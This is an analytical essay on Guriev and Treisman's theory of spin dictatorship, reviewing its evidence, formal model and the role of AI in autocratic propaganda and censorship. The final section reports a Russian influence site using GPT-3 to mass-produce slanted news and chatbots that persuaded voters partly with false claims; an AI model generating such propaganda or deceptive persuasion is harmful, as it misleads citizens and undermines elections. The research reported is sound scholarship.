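# Informational autocracy, spin dictatorship and artificial intelligence

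## What informational autocracy is and how strong the evidence for it is

An informational autocracy is a non-democratic regime whose ruler survives mainly by manipulating what citizens believe about the ruler's competence. The term comes from the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman. In their account, the typical twentieth-century dictator kept power by frightening people, while a growing number of dictators since then have kept it by persuading people that they govern well. Their 2019 paper, *Informational Autocrats*, sets out the idea with data on killings, prisoners, speeches and public opinion. Artificial intelligence can make propaganda, censorship and surveillance of opponents cheaper. How much that helps an autocrat depends partly on whether these regimes really rely on persuasion, and the evidence for that is uneven.

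Informational autocracy falls between overt dictatorship and democracy. An overt dictator rules by violence and publicizes it. Francisco Franco's Spain, for example, had a special sentence for prisoners whose executions the regime wanted reported in the newspapers. In a democracy, voters choose their leaders in free and fair elections and can remove them. An informational autocrat also holds elections, lets opposition parties run and leaves a few critical newspapers open, but dominates the mass media and harasses rivals, so that defeat is unlikely.

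Guriev and Treisman divide the population of such a country in two. An informed elite, roughly the people with higher education and good connections, can see how competent the ruler is. The general public cannot, and judges by living standards and by what it hears. To keep the elite from telling the public what it knows, the ruler can co-opt its members by paying for their silence or support, and can censor their messages. The ruler can also use propaganda to persuade the public that the government is performing well. In the formal model behind the theory, the public revolts if it concludes that the ruler is incompetent.

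Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore pioneered informational autocracy. Early in his rule, Lee held more than 100 political prisoners. Later he won over shareholders in the main newspaper companies, whose boards then censored the papers for him, and he took offending journalists to court. As Guriev explains in Project Syndicate's *Sergei Guriev Says More…*, bankruptcy bars a Singaporean from standing for parliament and defamation damages can be large, so one lost case can end a political career. When Malaysia's leader, Mahathir Mohamad, arrested the opposition politician Anwar Ibrahim under a security law in 1998, Lee berated Mahathir for not charging Anwar with an ordinary crime instead.

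In Alberto Fujimori's Peru, the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos paid television stations million-dollar bribes to slant their coverage. When an aide proposed death threats against a television magnate, Montesinos refused, mentioning the trouble Chile's Augusto Pinochet had brought on himself. He instead stripped the man of his Peruvian citizenship, which put him in breach of rules on foreign media ownership. The largest example of informational autocracy is Vladimir Putin's Russia before 2022. Russians could publish books that called Putin a dictator, but few people wanted to read them. Opponents mostly faced low-key harassment and fabricated court cases.

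Some of these rulers also fought brutal wars. Fujimori's regime crushed the Maoist guerrillas of Sendero Luminoso, and Putin's second Chechen war killed tens of thousands. Guriev and Treisman exclude such wars, arguing that democracies also fight insurgencies harshly. They look instead at how a ruler treats unarmed opponents and the public.

### What the 2022 book adds

Guriev and Treisman (2022), in *Spin Dictators*, presented the argument to a wider audience and renamed informational autocrats "spin dictators" and overt dictators "fear dictators". In Democracy Paradox's *Sergei Guriev Revisits Spin Dictators* (2023), Guriev says that the old and new names mean the same thing and that "spin" was easier to explain. He also distinguishes spin dictators from populists, who are usually democratic politicians with a particular kind of message, and from "competitive authoritarians", a label other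 scholars give to rulers who hold unfair but real elections. Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, for example, faced real competition at the polls but ruled by fear.

The book describes the method as five rules. The ruler should be popular, use that popularity to pack courts and redraw voting districts while it lasts, pretend to be a democrat, keep the country open to the world, and avoid violent repression or at least hide it.

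The opening chapter, *Fear and Spin*, sets out a numerical test that is more useful for weighing the theory. A ruler counts as a spin dictator if the country is a non-democracy, at least one opposition party may run in national elections, at least a few media outlets criticise the government every year, the state averages fewer than ten political killings a year, and the number of political prisoners stays below 1,000 every year. A fear dictator allows few or no critical outlets in at least one year, and either averages ten or more political killings a year or holds 1,000 or more political prisoners at some point. Fear dictators fell from 60% of the dictators who took office in the 1970s to less than a tenth of those who took office in the 2000s, while spin dictators rose from 13% to 53%. The rest are hybrids, who make up 29% of all cases between 1946 and 2015.

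Every condition in that test concerns elections, media or violence. The test doesn't measure whether citizens believe the propaganda, or even whether the ruler is popular, so a mild autocrat whom everybody despises but nobody can organise against would pass. The 53% is therefore evidence that the typical dictator now behaves differently. The claim that these dictators survive because of what people believe needs other evidence.

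The boundary between informational autocracy and democracy is also blurred, as Guriev and Treisman admit. They say Silvio Berlusconi's Italy and Cristina Kirchner's Argentina had features of both. In a French review, *Dictateur, dernier modèle*, Cohen (2023) finds the book very well informed but thinks it leaves open how these regimes relate to democracies.

### The fall in violence

For the 2019 article, Guriev and Treisman built a dataset of leaders who first took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years in a row. They classed a country as non-democratic if it scored below 6 on Polity, a widely used index that runs from −10 to +10. From more than 950 sources, including human rights reports, truth commissions and newspapers, they estimated how many non-violent people each regime killed for political reasons up to 2015. The count includes assassinations, executions,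 deaths of political prisoners in custody and the shooting of unarmed protesters, but excludes deaths in two-sided fighting. They averaged the killings over each leader's years in office and grouped leaders by the decade in which they took power. Complete yearly figures for political prisoners do not exist, so they used the year with the most prisoners under each leader.

| Share of dictators who… | Earlier cohort | 2000s cohort |
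|---|---|---|
| had more than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| held more than 1,000 political prisoners in the peak year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
| held more than 100 political prisoners in the peak year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
| faced allegations of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |
| first came to office by election | 14% (1970s) | 56% |

The decline in civil wars since the 1990s does not explain the drop in killings, which is steeper when Guriev and Treisman exclude every dictator whose rule overlapped with a civil war or major insurgency. Nor does the drop occur only because recent dictators have had less time to turn violent. Among leaders who served no more than ten years and had left office by the end of 2015, with the same exclusions, the share with more than ten killings a year falls from 61% in the 1970s cohort to 17% in the 2000s cohort. A separate dataset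 also shows a decline in mass killings, meaning episodes in which a state deliberately kills at least 1,000 non-combatants. Such killings were under way in 33% of non-democracies in 1992 and 12% in 2013.

The cohorts are small. The 2000s cohort has only 32 dictators, so the 28% represents nine people, and each leader moves the figure by three percentage points. Still, the sources would have to have missed about eleven other violent rulers for the share to match its 1980s level.

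The data may make recent rulers look milder than they are because, according to Guriev and Treisman's own theory, modern autocrats hide their violence and jail opponents for tax fraud. Guriev and Treisman argue that any bias works against their findings, since journalists and human rights groups now report abuses more fully than they did in the 1960s. Thousands of prisoners would be much harder to hide than a dozen murders, so the figures on prisoners are probably more reliable than those on killings. The data still seem to establish a broad decline up to 2015, though not its exact size.

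### What rulers say and what citizens believe

If modern autocrats want to look competent, their speeches should focus less on violence and more on the economy and public services than those of overt dictators. Guriev and Treisman compared broadcast speeches by seven overt dictators (Stalin, Hitler, Mussolini, Franco, Castro, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong Un), five informational autocrats (Lee, Putin, Hugo Chávez of Venezuela, Rafael Correa of Ecuador and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan) and six democrats, from Franklin Roosevelt to Barack Obama. They left out wartime speeches and counted words from three lists, on violence, economic performance and public services. Violent words made up 1.41% of the overt dictators' speech, 0.51% of the informational autocrats' and 0.65% of the democrats'. Economic words made up 0.99% of the overt dictators' speech, 2.28% of the informational autocrats'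 and 1.87% of the democrats', which reverses the order.

The sample is small, with only eighteen speakers, and the authors chose them partly by whose speeches they could find. Most of the overt dictators also come from an earlier, more violent period, which did affect how leaders spoke. Eisenhower, for example, used unusually violent words for a democrat, which the authors attribute to the Cold War. But the period cannot fully explain the difference, since Roosevelt and Nehru spoke in the same decades and scored low on violence, and Castro used more violent language than any of the democrats, including Eisenhower. The authors also drew their word lists only from the speeches of the overt dictators and the democrats, so the lists did not favour the result for the informational autocrats. However, the finding is about what these rulers want people to think, and people may not be persuaded.

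To study the audience, Guriev and Treisman used 2006 to 2017 data from the Gallup World Poll, which surveys about 1,000 people a year in each of more than 120 countries. They treated a completed university-level education as a rough marker of the informed elite, and compared graduates with other people in the same country and year to control for differences between countries. Gallup asked respondents whether the media have a lot of freedom. In countries with a free press, graduates and non-graduates gave the same answers. As actual press freedom falls, graduates become less likely than non-graduates to say the media are free, by up to almost 8 percentage points, which is the pattern successful hidden censorship would produce.

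A second question asked whether people approve of their country's leadership. Graduates are less likely than others to approve in autocracies, but about as likely or slightly more likely to approve in consolidated democracies.

Such answers may reflect fear rather than belief, since a frightened respondent will praise the leader to an interviewer. Comparing people within one country removes the general level of fear but not differences in fear between groups. If graduates feel safer criticizing the leader, they will look more critical than others even when everyone privately agrees. If they hide more of their criticism because they have more to lose, the true gap is wider than the measured one. Gallup asks direct questions, which cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

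Guriev and Treisman concede that polling in unfree societies is difficult, but say most experts accept that Putin, Chávez and Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan enjoyed real support for long periods. The changes in Putin's ratings are some evidence that his support was real. By Guriev's figures in the Project Syndicate interview, his approval rose to about 90% after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 and had fallen to 59% by May 2020. A fall of thirty points would be unlikely if people had been too scared to criticise him. This argument applies only to Russia before 2022. About the years since, Treisman says in Meduza's *Putin's 'fear dictatorship'* (2023) that intimidation breeds conformism and superficial loyalty, so nobody knows how deep the nationalist feeling in the polls runs.

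The education gap could also have causes other than superior knowledge. Guriev and Treisman checked whether general gloominess or income explains it. Graduates in autocracies report higher life satisfaction than other people, and education still goes with lower approval when income is taken into account. But the same gap appears in flawed democracies (those with Polity scores of 6 to 8), which have no dictator, so graduates may just be harder on corrupt or badly run governments of any kind. Guriev's research with Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, which he describes in the Democracy Paradox interview, fits this explanation. It found that the spread of mobile broadband lowered confidence in nearly all governments except the very clean ones. Educated people may also disapprove of these rulers for insulting them, whether or not they know more about the rulers' competence. *Fear and Spin*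 describes the rulers calling the informed unpatriotic and elitist to turn the public against them.

The result on the media question is harder to explain away, because the gap widens as censorship tightens. But the survey data don't allow the most useful comparison, between informational autocracies and overt dictatorships, because Gallup has no polls from North Korea or Syria in these years and only one from Cuba.

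### Why rulers changed their methods

Guriev and Treisman's favoured explanation is modernisation, especially the spread of higher education. A modern economy needs graduates, but graduates have the skills to organise an opposition, which makes crude repression harder. While the educated remain a minority and the state can dominate the mass media, manipulation is an easier way to rule. Growth then enlarges the educated class until silencing it costs too much. On this view, spin delays democracy but does not prevent it, except in oil states. Taiwan moved from overt dictatorship through informational autocracy to democracy, while Singapore remains an informational autocracy and is, Guriev says, the only rich non-democracy without oil.

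Other changes came at the same time. The Cold War ended, and with it the West's reason for excusing brutal anti-communist allies. Human rights groups and global media made violence more visible. Guriev and Treisman accept that all of these contributed, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the cause they propose, rising education. Education rose as violence fell, but that is a correlation. Guriev adds that modernisation abroad matters as well as modernisation at home. YouTube arrived everywhere at about the same time, so there are few independent cases to compare.

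Two rival accounts would do more damage to the theory, because they deny that persuasion replaced fear. One holds that dictators have become more efficient at repression, since a milder punishment deters just as well if surveillance makes detection more likely. The book replies that rulers should use more repression if it becomes more efficient, and that a ruler who relied on deterrence would have no reason to hide the punishments or to work so hard at being liked. The second reply is stronger, because rulers could use more repression in total and still kill fewer people.

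The other account is that richer citizens rebel less because they have more to lose. The authors cite evidence against it from the World Values Survey of 2017–20, in which rich respondents were more willing than poor ones to justify political violence in 9 of 19 authoritarian states. That is slightly under half, so it is weak evidence against the account. Their evidence on behaviour is stronger, since in 14 of 20 non-democracies rich respondents were more likely than poor ones to say they had attended a peaceful demonstration.

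### Russia, Turkey and a return to fear

The book went to press before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, after which Russia, the theory's best-known example, no longer fit it. Treisman had already called Putin "slightly more violently repressive" in the American Economic Association's *Autocracies in the information age* (2020). In July 2023 he told Meduza that it was only reasonable to classify Russia as a fear dictatorship, though some manipulation remained. This shift seems to have begun before the invasion. FREE Network's *Censorship in Russia* charts deliberate internet shutdowns from 2016 to 2025 and shows a sharp rise in Russia that starts in 2021 and speeds up after the invasion.

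Guriev argues that spin takes skill and that Putin's team ran short of it. The educated middle class was growing, incomes were not growing fast enough, and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny used social media better than the Kremlin did. Putin tried to repeat the success of Crimea, failed to win quickly, and fell back on censorship and terror. Treisman puts more weight on Putin's state of mind. In his account, Putin lost faith in manipulation and turned from political advisers and liberal economists to the security services. Both men think their theory allows for the change, and they had written in 2019 that such regimes can revert. Guriev calls the reversal a sign of weakness and points to Venezuela, where Nicolás Maduro took up open repression after succeeding the far more charismatic Chávez.

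Turkey is harder to classify. In March 2025 police arrested Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, on corruption charges. *After Crackdown, Is Turkey an Autocracy?* (Esen and Gumuscu, 2025) notes that the arrest came on the day of his party's presidential primary, which he looked set to win. Prosecutors are seeking a prison sentence of up to 2,352 years. *No tanks required* (Kurt, 2026) reports that in 2026 police also arrested the opposition mayors of Uşak and Bursa, the latter with 54 other suspects, and that Ankara's mayor is under investigation for allegedly using municipal cars to reach an election rally. *Erdogan's race to avoid Orbán's fate* (Pousadela, 2026) argues that Erdoğan stepped up the campaign against the opposition after Viktor Orbán lost power in Hungary in April 2026.

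All these charges are non-political on their face, as Lee advised. But a pretext works only if people believe it, and İmamoğlu's arrest brought huge protests. Once the public sees through the charge, the prosecution serves as a threat to the next candidate. By the book's own numbers, Turkey may have left the spin category long before the arrest. The regime detained tens of thousands of people after the failed coup of 2016, and the authors classify Erdoğan as a spin dictator only "until at least 2016".

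Scholars of Turkey mostly ask instead whether elections there are still competitive. In ECPS's *Professor Barkey*, the Middle East specialist Henri Barkey says they are not and calls the system fully authoritarian. *How to Fight Turkey's Authoritarian Turn (2025)* says the country may be moving towards the Russian and Venezuelan type of regime, but predicts that Erdoğan will run into material and coercive limits. A country can lose electoral competition without returning to rule by fear. In Singapore, for example, one party has won more than 89% of the seats in every parliamentary election since independence.

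The Turkish case also suggests that if foreign disapproval helps deter open repression, that deterrent can weaken. Brookings' *Empowered abroad, Erdoğan arrests his top domestic rival* describes Western governments holding back their criticism because they need Turkey for European defence.

The theory is hard to refute with single countries because it allows for spin, democracy and a return to fear. Leaders who took office in the 2010s would be a fairer test, but Guriev and Treisman's counts of killings and prisoners stop in 2015. A rising share of fear dictators among those leaders, especially in well-educated countries, would be evidence against the theory, as would fear dictatorships that last. Guriev argued in 2023 that Putin's switch to fear had shortened the regime's life expectancy. Putin still held power at the end of 2025, which does not refute the claim but does not support it so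 far.

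## How the model works and what cheaper tools would change

A ruler can survive by persuasion only if citizens learn something from propaganda even though they know the ruler has reason to lie. *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) presents a formal model in which this happens. The formulas below come from the May 2016 revision.

### The game, step by step

In the model a ruler is either competent or incompetent, and national income in any year is either high or low. High income is more likely under a competent ruler. The players move in this order:

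1. The ruler and the informed elite learn whether the ruler is competent and what the year's income is. The general public learns neither.
2. The ruler divides the income between living standards, which include public services, and three kinds of manipulation: propaganda, censorship and payments to the elite.
3. Each of several groups in the elite either takes the payment and stays silent, or refuses it and tells the public that the ruler is incompetent.
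4. Censorship blocks some share of the critical messages.
5. Citizens see their own living standards, the propaganda and any critical message that got through. They then revolt or stay at home.

Citizens cannot see how much the ruler spent on manipulation. If the propaganda fails to convince, or a critical message arrives, they know for certain that the ruler is incompetent, and they revolt. If the propaganda convinces them and no critical message arrives, they decide whether to revolt based on their living standards.

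A competent ruler never pays for manipulation, because showing real competence costs nothing and Guriev and Treisman assume that the elite cannot convincingly call a competent ruler incompetent. An incompetent ruler always loses power in a bad year, because there is no money to spare for manipulation. Cutting living standards below the usual bad-year level to fund it would itself prove incompetence.

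In a good year, an incompetent ruler can pass for a competent one who had bad luck. To do this, the ruler keeps living standards at the level of a bad year and spends the difference between a good year's income and a bad year's on manipulation.

### Why citizens believe propaganda

Propaganda in the model covers anything that makes the ruler's claim to competence more convincing, from slanted news to a quarrel with a foreign power that can be blamed for a weak economy. A competent ruler always sends a convincing message, while an incompetent one has to pay to fake the evidence, which sometimes fails. A convincing message is therefore more likely to come from a competent ruler, so a rational citizen who receives one should think better of the ruler, even knowing that some are false.

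Citizens who see low living standards but good signals about their ruler have two possible explanations. Either a competent ruler had a bad year, or an incompetent ruler had a good year and spent the proceeds on deceiving them. They weigh the two using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given new evidence. The second explanation becomes more likely the more often incompetent rulers succeed at deception. Citizens revolt only if they expect the average replacement to be better than the ruler by enough to outweigh what they would lose in a revolt.

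Russian polling from the mid-2010s fits this picture of partial trust. In Levada Center figures that Guriev and Treisman cite, 69% of Russians got their national news mostly from state television. Only 21% thought television gave a full and objective picture, but another 46% thought they could extract a lot of useful and objective information from it. People may also watch state television out of habit, so these figures don't confirm the model.

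### Paying critics or silencing them

An incompetent ruler survives only if the propaganda convinces the public and no critical message reaches them. The chance of survival is the product of those two probabilities, so propaganda complements both censorship and co-optation. Silencing the elite does little for a ruler whose propaganda convinces nobody. Censorship and co-optation are substitutes because both stop critical messages from reaching the public, so a ruler who has bought off the whole elite has nothing left to censor.

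The ruler therefore combines propaganda with one of the other two, and the model has an equilibrium of each kind. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. For an incompetent ruler who has a good year, the chance of surviving it is:

- with censorship, ΔY² / (4P̂X̂)
- with co-optation, ΔY / (P̂(1 + α)), where α = (βθ̄ − K)I / (P̂N)

| Symbol | Meaning |
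|---|---|
| ΔY | The gap between national income in a good year and a bad one |
| P̂ | What an incompetent ruler would have to spend to make propaganda certain to convince |
| X̂ | What it would cost to block every critical message if the whole elite joined the opposition |
| θ̄ | The chance that a new ruler is competent, which is also citizens' starting belief about the present one |
| β | The future benefit to each citizen of having a competent ruler instead of an incompetent one |
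| K | The cost of a revolt to each citizen |
| I | The informed elite's share of the population |
| N | The number of groups in the elite |
| α | The cost of buying the elite's silence, relative to the cost of propaganda |
| ξ1, ξ0 | The chance of a good year under a competent ruler (ξ1) and an incompetent one (ξ0), used further below |

The censorship formula comes from splitting the budget in half. One half buys propaganda that convinces with probability ΔY/(2P̂), and the other pays for blocking a share ΔY/(2X̂) of the elite's messages. The formula is the product of these two terms.

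The co-optation formula depends on how large a bribe it takes to keep an elite group silent. Replacing a ruler known to be incompetent is worth βθ̄ − K to each citizen. A group that stays silent gives up its chance of causing that replacement, so the ruler has to pay at least what the chance is worth. When there are many groups, each has little influence alone and accepts a small bribe. But a group's message matters only if the propaganda would otherwise have worked, so better propaganda raises the bribe each group requires. In equilibrium the ruler pays the elite α for every 1 spent on propaganda. If α is 2.5, bribes take five-sevenths of the budget.

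Sometimes both equilibria are possible, and the outcome depends on what members of the elite expect of one another. If one group refuses its payment, the ruler spends the money saved on more censorship and more propaganda. The added censorship makes speaking out less worthwhile for other groups, but the added propaganda makes it more worthwhile. If the effect of propaganda is stronger, one refusal can lead to others until the whole elite is in opposition.

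Where both equilibria exist, co-optation gives the ruler a better chance of staying in power. A ruler who pays the elite can always switch to censorship, and would if it worked better. Switching from censorship to co-optation is harder because the elite would demand too large a payment. Guriev and Treisman suggest this is one reason similar dictatorships use different methods. In 2013, Iran had the world's strictest limits on internet content, while Morocco, whose monarchy prefers patronage, had some of the loosest. They differ in many other ways, so the comparison only illustrates the idea.

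Bribery and censorship can also be complements when some critics have stronger scruples than others, because the regime may do best to bribe the less scrupulous and silence the rest. Fujimori's Peru seems to fit this case, since Montesinos bribed most of the television stations and used citizenship law against an owner who would not cooperate.

### Why violence gives the ruler away

In an extension of the model, the ruler can also spend on police and troops, which raises K, the cost of a revolt. Guriev and Treisman find that rulers use force against the public only when they cannot survive without it, because the other tools achieve more for the same money. Since a competent ruler never needs force, citizens who see violence can infer that the ruler is incompetent.

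Threats against individual members of the elite work differently, because fear can replace part of the bribe. But the public might find out about any threat, so the ruler uses threats only when exposure is unlikely. Strictly, the public could also infer that a ruler is incompetent from bribery or censorship, since competent rulers don't use those either, but Guriev and Treisman assume that they are easier to hide.

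The result also depends on force being expensive. A ruler who could afford enough force to make revolt pointless would always use it and ignore the other tools. The 2016 model therefore describes what a ruler does once mass repression has become too costly. Why it became so costly is the subject of the historical argument about education, trade and global media.

Evidence that visible violence backfires is mixed. Guriev and Treisman cite a study by Sutton, Butcher and Svensson of 46 violent crackdowns on unarmed protest between 1989 and 2011, each with more than 25 deaths. The crackdowns provoked further protest in 30% of cases and led members of the security forces to defect in 17%, so at least half had neither effect. Repression backfired more often in richer countries and where the opposition had its own media, as the theory predicts.

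Rulers may have a simpler reason to avoid bloodshed: their own safety after leaving office. In a 2018 draft of their article on informational autocrats, Guriev and Treisman examined the fates of long-serving dictators who left office between 1946 and 2013. Within a year of leaving, 36% of those with no recorded political killings suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 88% of those with more than 10,000 killings a year. These figures leave out violent rulers who were still in power, and violence may have helped them stay there.

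### How many people know the truth

In the published version of the theory, *A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020), a country's type of regime depends on the size of its informed elite. Informational autocracy prevails over overt dictatorship once the elite is large enough, but gives way to democracy when the elite is too large to bribe or censor.

*Information Autocrats*, a research brief by Guriev and Treisman (2019), includes a second variable, which is how much better the state is than independent media at reaching the public. This variable determines the outcome at middle levels of development, where both democracy and informational autocracy are possible.

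The 2016 formulas partly explain this. A larger elite raises α, so buying its silence costs more. It probably also raises X̂, because there are more messages to block. Either effect lowers the chance of survival. The formulas do not explain why a small elite should favour overt dictatorship, because the 2016 draft assumes that force is too expensive to rely on.

### What happens when the tools get cheaper

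Better technology could lower both P̂ and X̂. The example below, which Guriev and Treisman did not run, shows how the formulas behave. Its values are invented and are not estimates for any real country. Let ΔY = 0.3, (βθ̄ − K)I/N = 2.5, θ̄ = 0.5, K/β = 0.1, ξ1 = 0.9 and ξ0 = 0.5. Citizens then revolt if they think the chance that the ruler is competent is below θ̄ − K/β = 0.4.

| P̂ and X̂ | α | Chance of survival with censorship | Citizens' belief in the censoring ruler after good signals | Chance of survival with co-optation |
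|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.0225 | 0.90 | 0.086 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 0.36 by the formula, but citizens revolt | 0.36 | 0.11 by the formula, but the ruler would rather censor |

Cutting the costs from 1 to 0.5 quadruples the chance of survival with censorship, because propaganda and censorship both become twice as effective. With co-optation, the chance rises only from 0.086 to 0.10, because better propaganda also raises the price of the elite's silence. With these numbers the co-optation formula reduces to 0.3/(P̂ + 2.5), so the chance would be only 0.12 even if propaganda were free.

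The second halving eliminates both equilibria. Under censorship, an incompetent ruler with a good year would now succeed 36% of the time. Citizens know this, so good signals leave them only 36% confident in the ruler, below the 40% they require, and they revolt. Co-optation fails because censorship is now so cheap that a ruler who was paying the elite would stop paying and censor instead.

Rearranging the draft's conditions gives the highest chance of survival at which citizens still believe good signals:

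(1/(θ̄ − K/β) − 1) × θ̄/(1 − θ̄) × (1 − ξ1)/ξ0

In the example, the ceiling is 0.30. Neither P̂ nor X̂ appears in the expression for it, so cheaper tools can bring a ruler up to the ceiling but cannot raise it. If both costs fall together, the ruler stops using co-optation at about 0.47, and censorship reaches the ceiling at about 0.27.

Below that, only one of the draft's equilibria remains, in which citizens revolt whenever living standards are low, no matter how good the signals are. Every incompetent ruler then falls, and so does a competent ruler if living standards happen to be low. In the example, this equilibrium also exists at the higher costs, so an incompetent ruler survives at those costs only if citizens and the elite settle on one of the other two equilibria.

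Cheap tools can also wear down a ruler's reputation before the ceiling is reached. In a multi-period version of the game, citizens revise their opinion each time they see low living standards and good signals. In the example, their opinion of a surviving ruler rises if the chance of survival is below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.3, the ruler is more likely to survive any single good year but loses some trust each time, until citizens revolt despite good signals.

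The model produces a sudden collapse at the ceiling because it allows only two levels of income. When Guriev and Treisman let income vary continuously, citizens become gradually more likely to revolt as living standards fall. In that version, cheaper propaganda leads an incompetent ruler to spend less on manipulation and more on living standards, because citizens trust good news less.

Rising education lowers a dictator's chance of survival. If the elite in the example doubles in size and X̂ doubles with it, while P̂ stays at 1, that chance falls from 0.0225 to 0.011 with censorship and from 0.086 to 0.05 with co-optation. Technology would have to keep getting cheaper to offset the growth of the informed public.

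The ceiling exists only because everyone in the model knows what manipulation costs. If costs fell to 0.25 but citizens still thought they were 0.5, citizens would keep trusting good signals, and a censoring ruler would survive a good year 36% of the time. An improvement in propaganda therefore helps the ruler more if the public doesn't notice it. Real citizens probably learn about new methods with a delay, which would give a ruler a temporary advantage.

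### Rival messages, the ruler's own ignorance and the role of force

The opposition has very little to do in the model. Critics send messages for free, and the public revolts as soon as it learns the truth. In practice, people who despise a ruler may stay at home because nobody wants to protest first. Guriev and Treisman deliberately leave out that problem, so their model does not cover the value of tools that stop people organising.

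Cheaper persuasion can also help a regime's opponents. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) models a regime and an opposition leader who both pay for their messages. The two sides campaign only when the regime is neither very strong nor very weak, because otherwise the outcome is clear in advance. If both sides get the same technology, the ruler's net gain could be small and would matter mainly in close contests.

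Censorship may also deprive the ruler of information. In *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues point out that it makes propaganda more effective but blocks information the government needs when deciding whether to repress. This problem does not arise in Guriev and Treisman's model, where the ruler knows everything relevant from the start. In the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, a government that can censor with complete precision ends up with propaganda that gives citizens no information, and repression is a last resort when censorship fails.

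Other theorists dispute that persuasion replaces force. Talgatova's review, *Information Control in Autocracies* (2026), contrasts Guriev and Treisman, who treat propaganda as an alternative to repression, with work that finds the two rising together. Gitmez, Molavi and Sonin (2025), in *Propaganda and Repression in Diverse Societies*, argue that persuasion is more effective when opponents face harsher punishment, because someone who risks prison for protesting needs less convincing to stay at home. If the regime can also single out its less supportive citizens for repression, it manipulates the rest more intensively. Propaganda works less well in diverse societies, so regimes there have to rely more on repression.

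*The Dictator's Dilemma* (Gitmez and Sonin, 2023) shows that, in its model, when citizens choose which individual sources to receive information from, the dictator can do no better than send one public message to everyone. If that holds outside the model, tailoring propaganda to each citizen gains the ruler less than one might expect.

In Guriev and Treisman's model, force can support persuasion. They note that a limited amount can restore an equilibrium when none exists without force. In the worked example with costs at 0.25, raising K/β from 0.10 to 0.15 lowers the confidence in the ruler that citizens require from 0.40 to 0.35. Their confidence is 0.36, so the censorship equilibrium returns.

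The dispute therefore depends largely on what citizens infer from violence. If they take it as proof that the ruler is incompetent, the ruler has to hide it or avoid it. If they already expect harsh punishment, or accept that the victims are criminals, they learn nothing new about the ruler from violence but are still deterred by it. In that case, cheap propaganda could make force more attractive, because a ruler whose messages have lost credibility can compensate by making revolt more dangerous.

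## AI in propaganda and censorship, and the Hungarian election of 2026

Guriev and Treisman finished *Spin Dictators* before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so their theory was based on television, newspapers and social media. Guriev's later remarks about the internet also apply to AI. In the 2023 Democracy Paradox interview, he says that successful authoritarians are the ones who manage to censor social media, and that a successful spin dictator does it quietly and deniably, which not everybody can do easily. On that view, AI should help an informational autocrat if it makes hidden censorship easier. It could also help by making propaganda cheaper, provided people still believe it.

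### Propaganda at lower cost

A generative model produces text, pictures or video from a short instruction. Propagandists once needed a writer for every version of a story. They can now use a model to write one version for pensioners and another for students, translate both and adjust the tone, at almost no extra cost.

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) measured what happened when a Russian influence operation began using generative AI. Its site, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. It planted false stories, including one about President Zelensky buying luxury yachts, among ordinary news that made the site look genuine. At first the operators copied the ordinary news almost word for word, largely from The Gateway Pundit and RT. From 20 September 2023 they had OpenAI's GPT-3 rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media.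 Wack and colleagues could date the change because an article from the first day still carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it. Other leaked notes gave the slant the operators wanted, such as favouring Republicans, and included importance scores for source articles, which the operators presumably used to choose among them.

The data cover 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. Its average topic entropy, which measures how far an article spreads over several topics, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Because this measures individual articles, it is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered a wider range of topics. Its sources did become more varied.

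Wack and colleagues tested persuasion in a survey experiment with 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Both sets substantially raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The older, copied articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

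AI therefore seems to have let the operators produce more articles that were about as persuasive as before, though other things may have changed inside the operation at the same time. The gain is smaller than it sounds, because the relevant cost in Guriev and Treisman's model is that of convincing the public, and a second article on the same theme may add little to the first. American readers of an unfamiliar website are also a poor guide to how citizens who have watched a ruler's television channels for years would respond.

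AI may influence voters more through conversation than through the volume of content it produces. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* reports that a team led by Hause Lin studied voters in the United States, Canada and Poland before recent elections and found chatbots about four times as persuasive as traditional campaign videos. One likely reason is that a chatbot can answer a voter's specific objections. The chatbots made some false claims, and those supporting right-wing candidates made more than those supporting centrists.

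*Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism* (Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley, 2026) draws on 93 interviews to compare Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey. It finds that political, economic and social circumstances shape the adoption of generative AI more than its technical capacities do. Political elites adapt methods they already use, such as bots and crudely edited videos, to suit their own country. The paper also argues that this propaganda consolidates elite power, but interviews are better evidence of how propagandists work than of whether the public believes them.

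### Filters and refusals

The simplest automated filters block posts that contain banned words, and users evade them with misspellings and euphemisms. A language model can classify posts by meaning, so it can also catch paraphrases. A platform can run it on every post without hiring more censors.

China has gone furthest in writing political control into the rules for AI. It isn't an informational autocracy by Guriev and Treisman's test, because no opposition party may run in national elections, but informational autocrats can use its methods. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how the state leaves censorship to companies and punishes those that do it badly. Rules issued in 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and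 register its algorithm before release, and 238 services completed the registration in 2024. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the internet regulator reported that companies' systems had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive content.

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones, released or tested in 2023 and 2025. They asked 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from events censored on social media, Wikipedia pages blocked by the government, and Human Rights Watch reports. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

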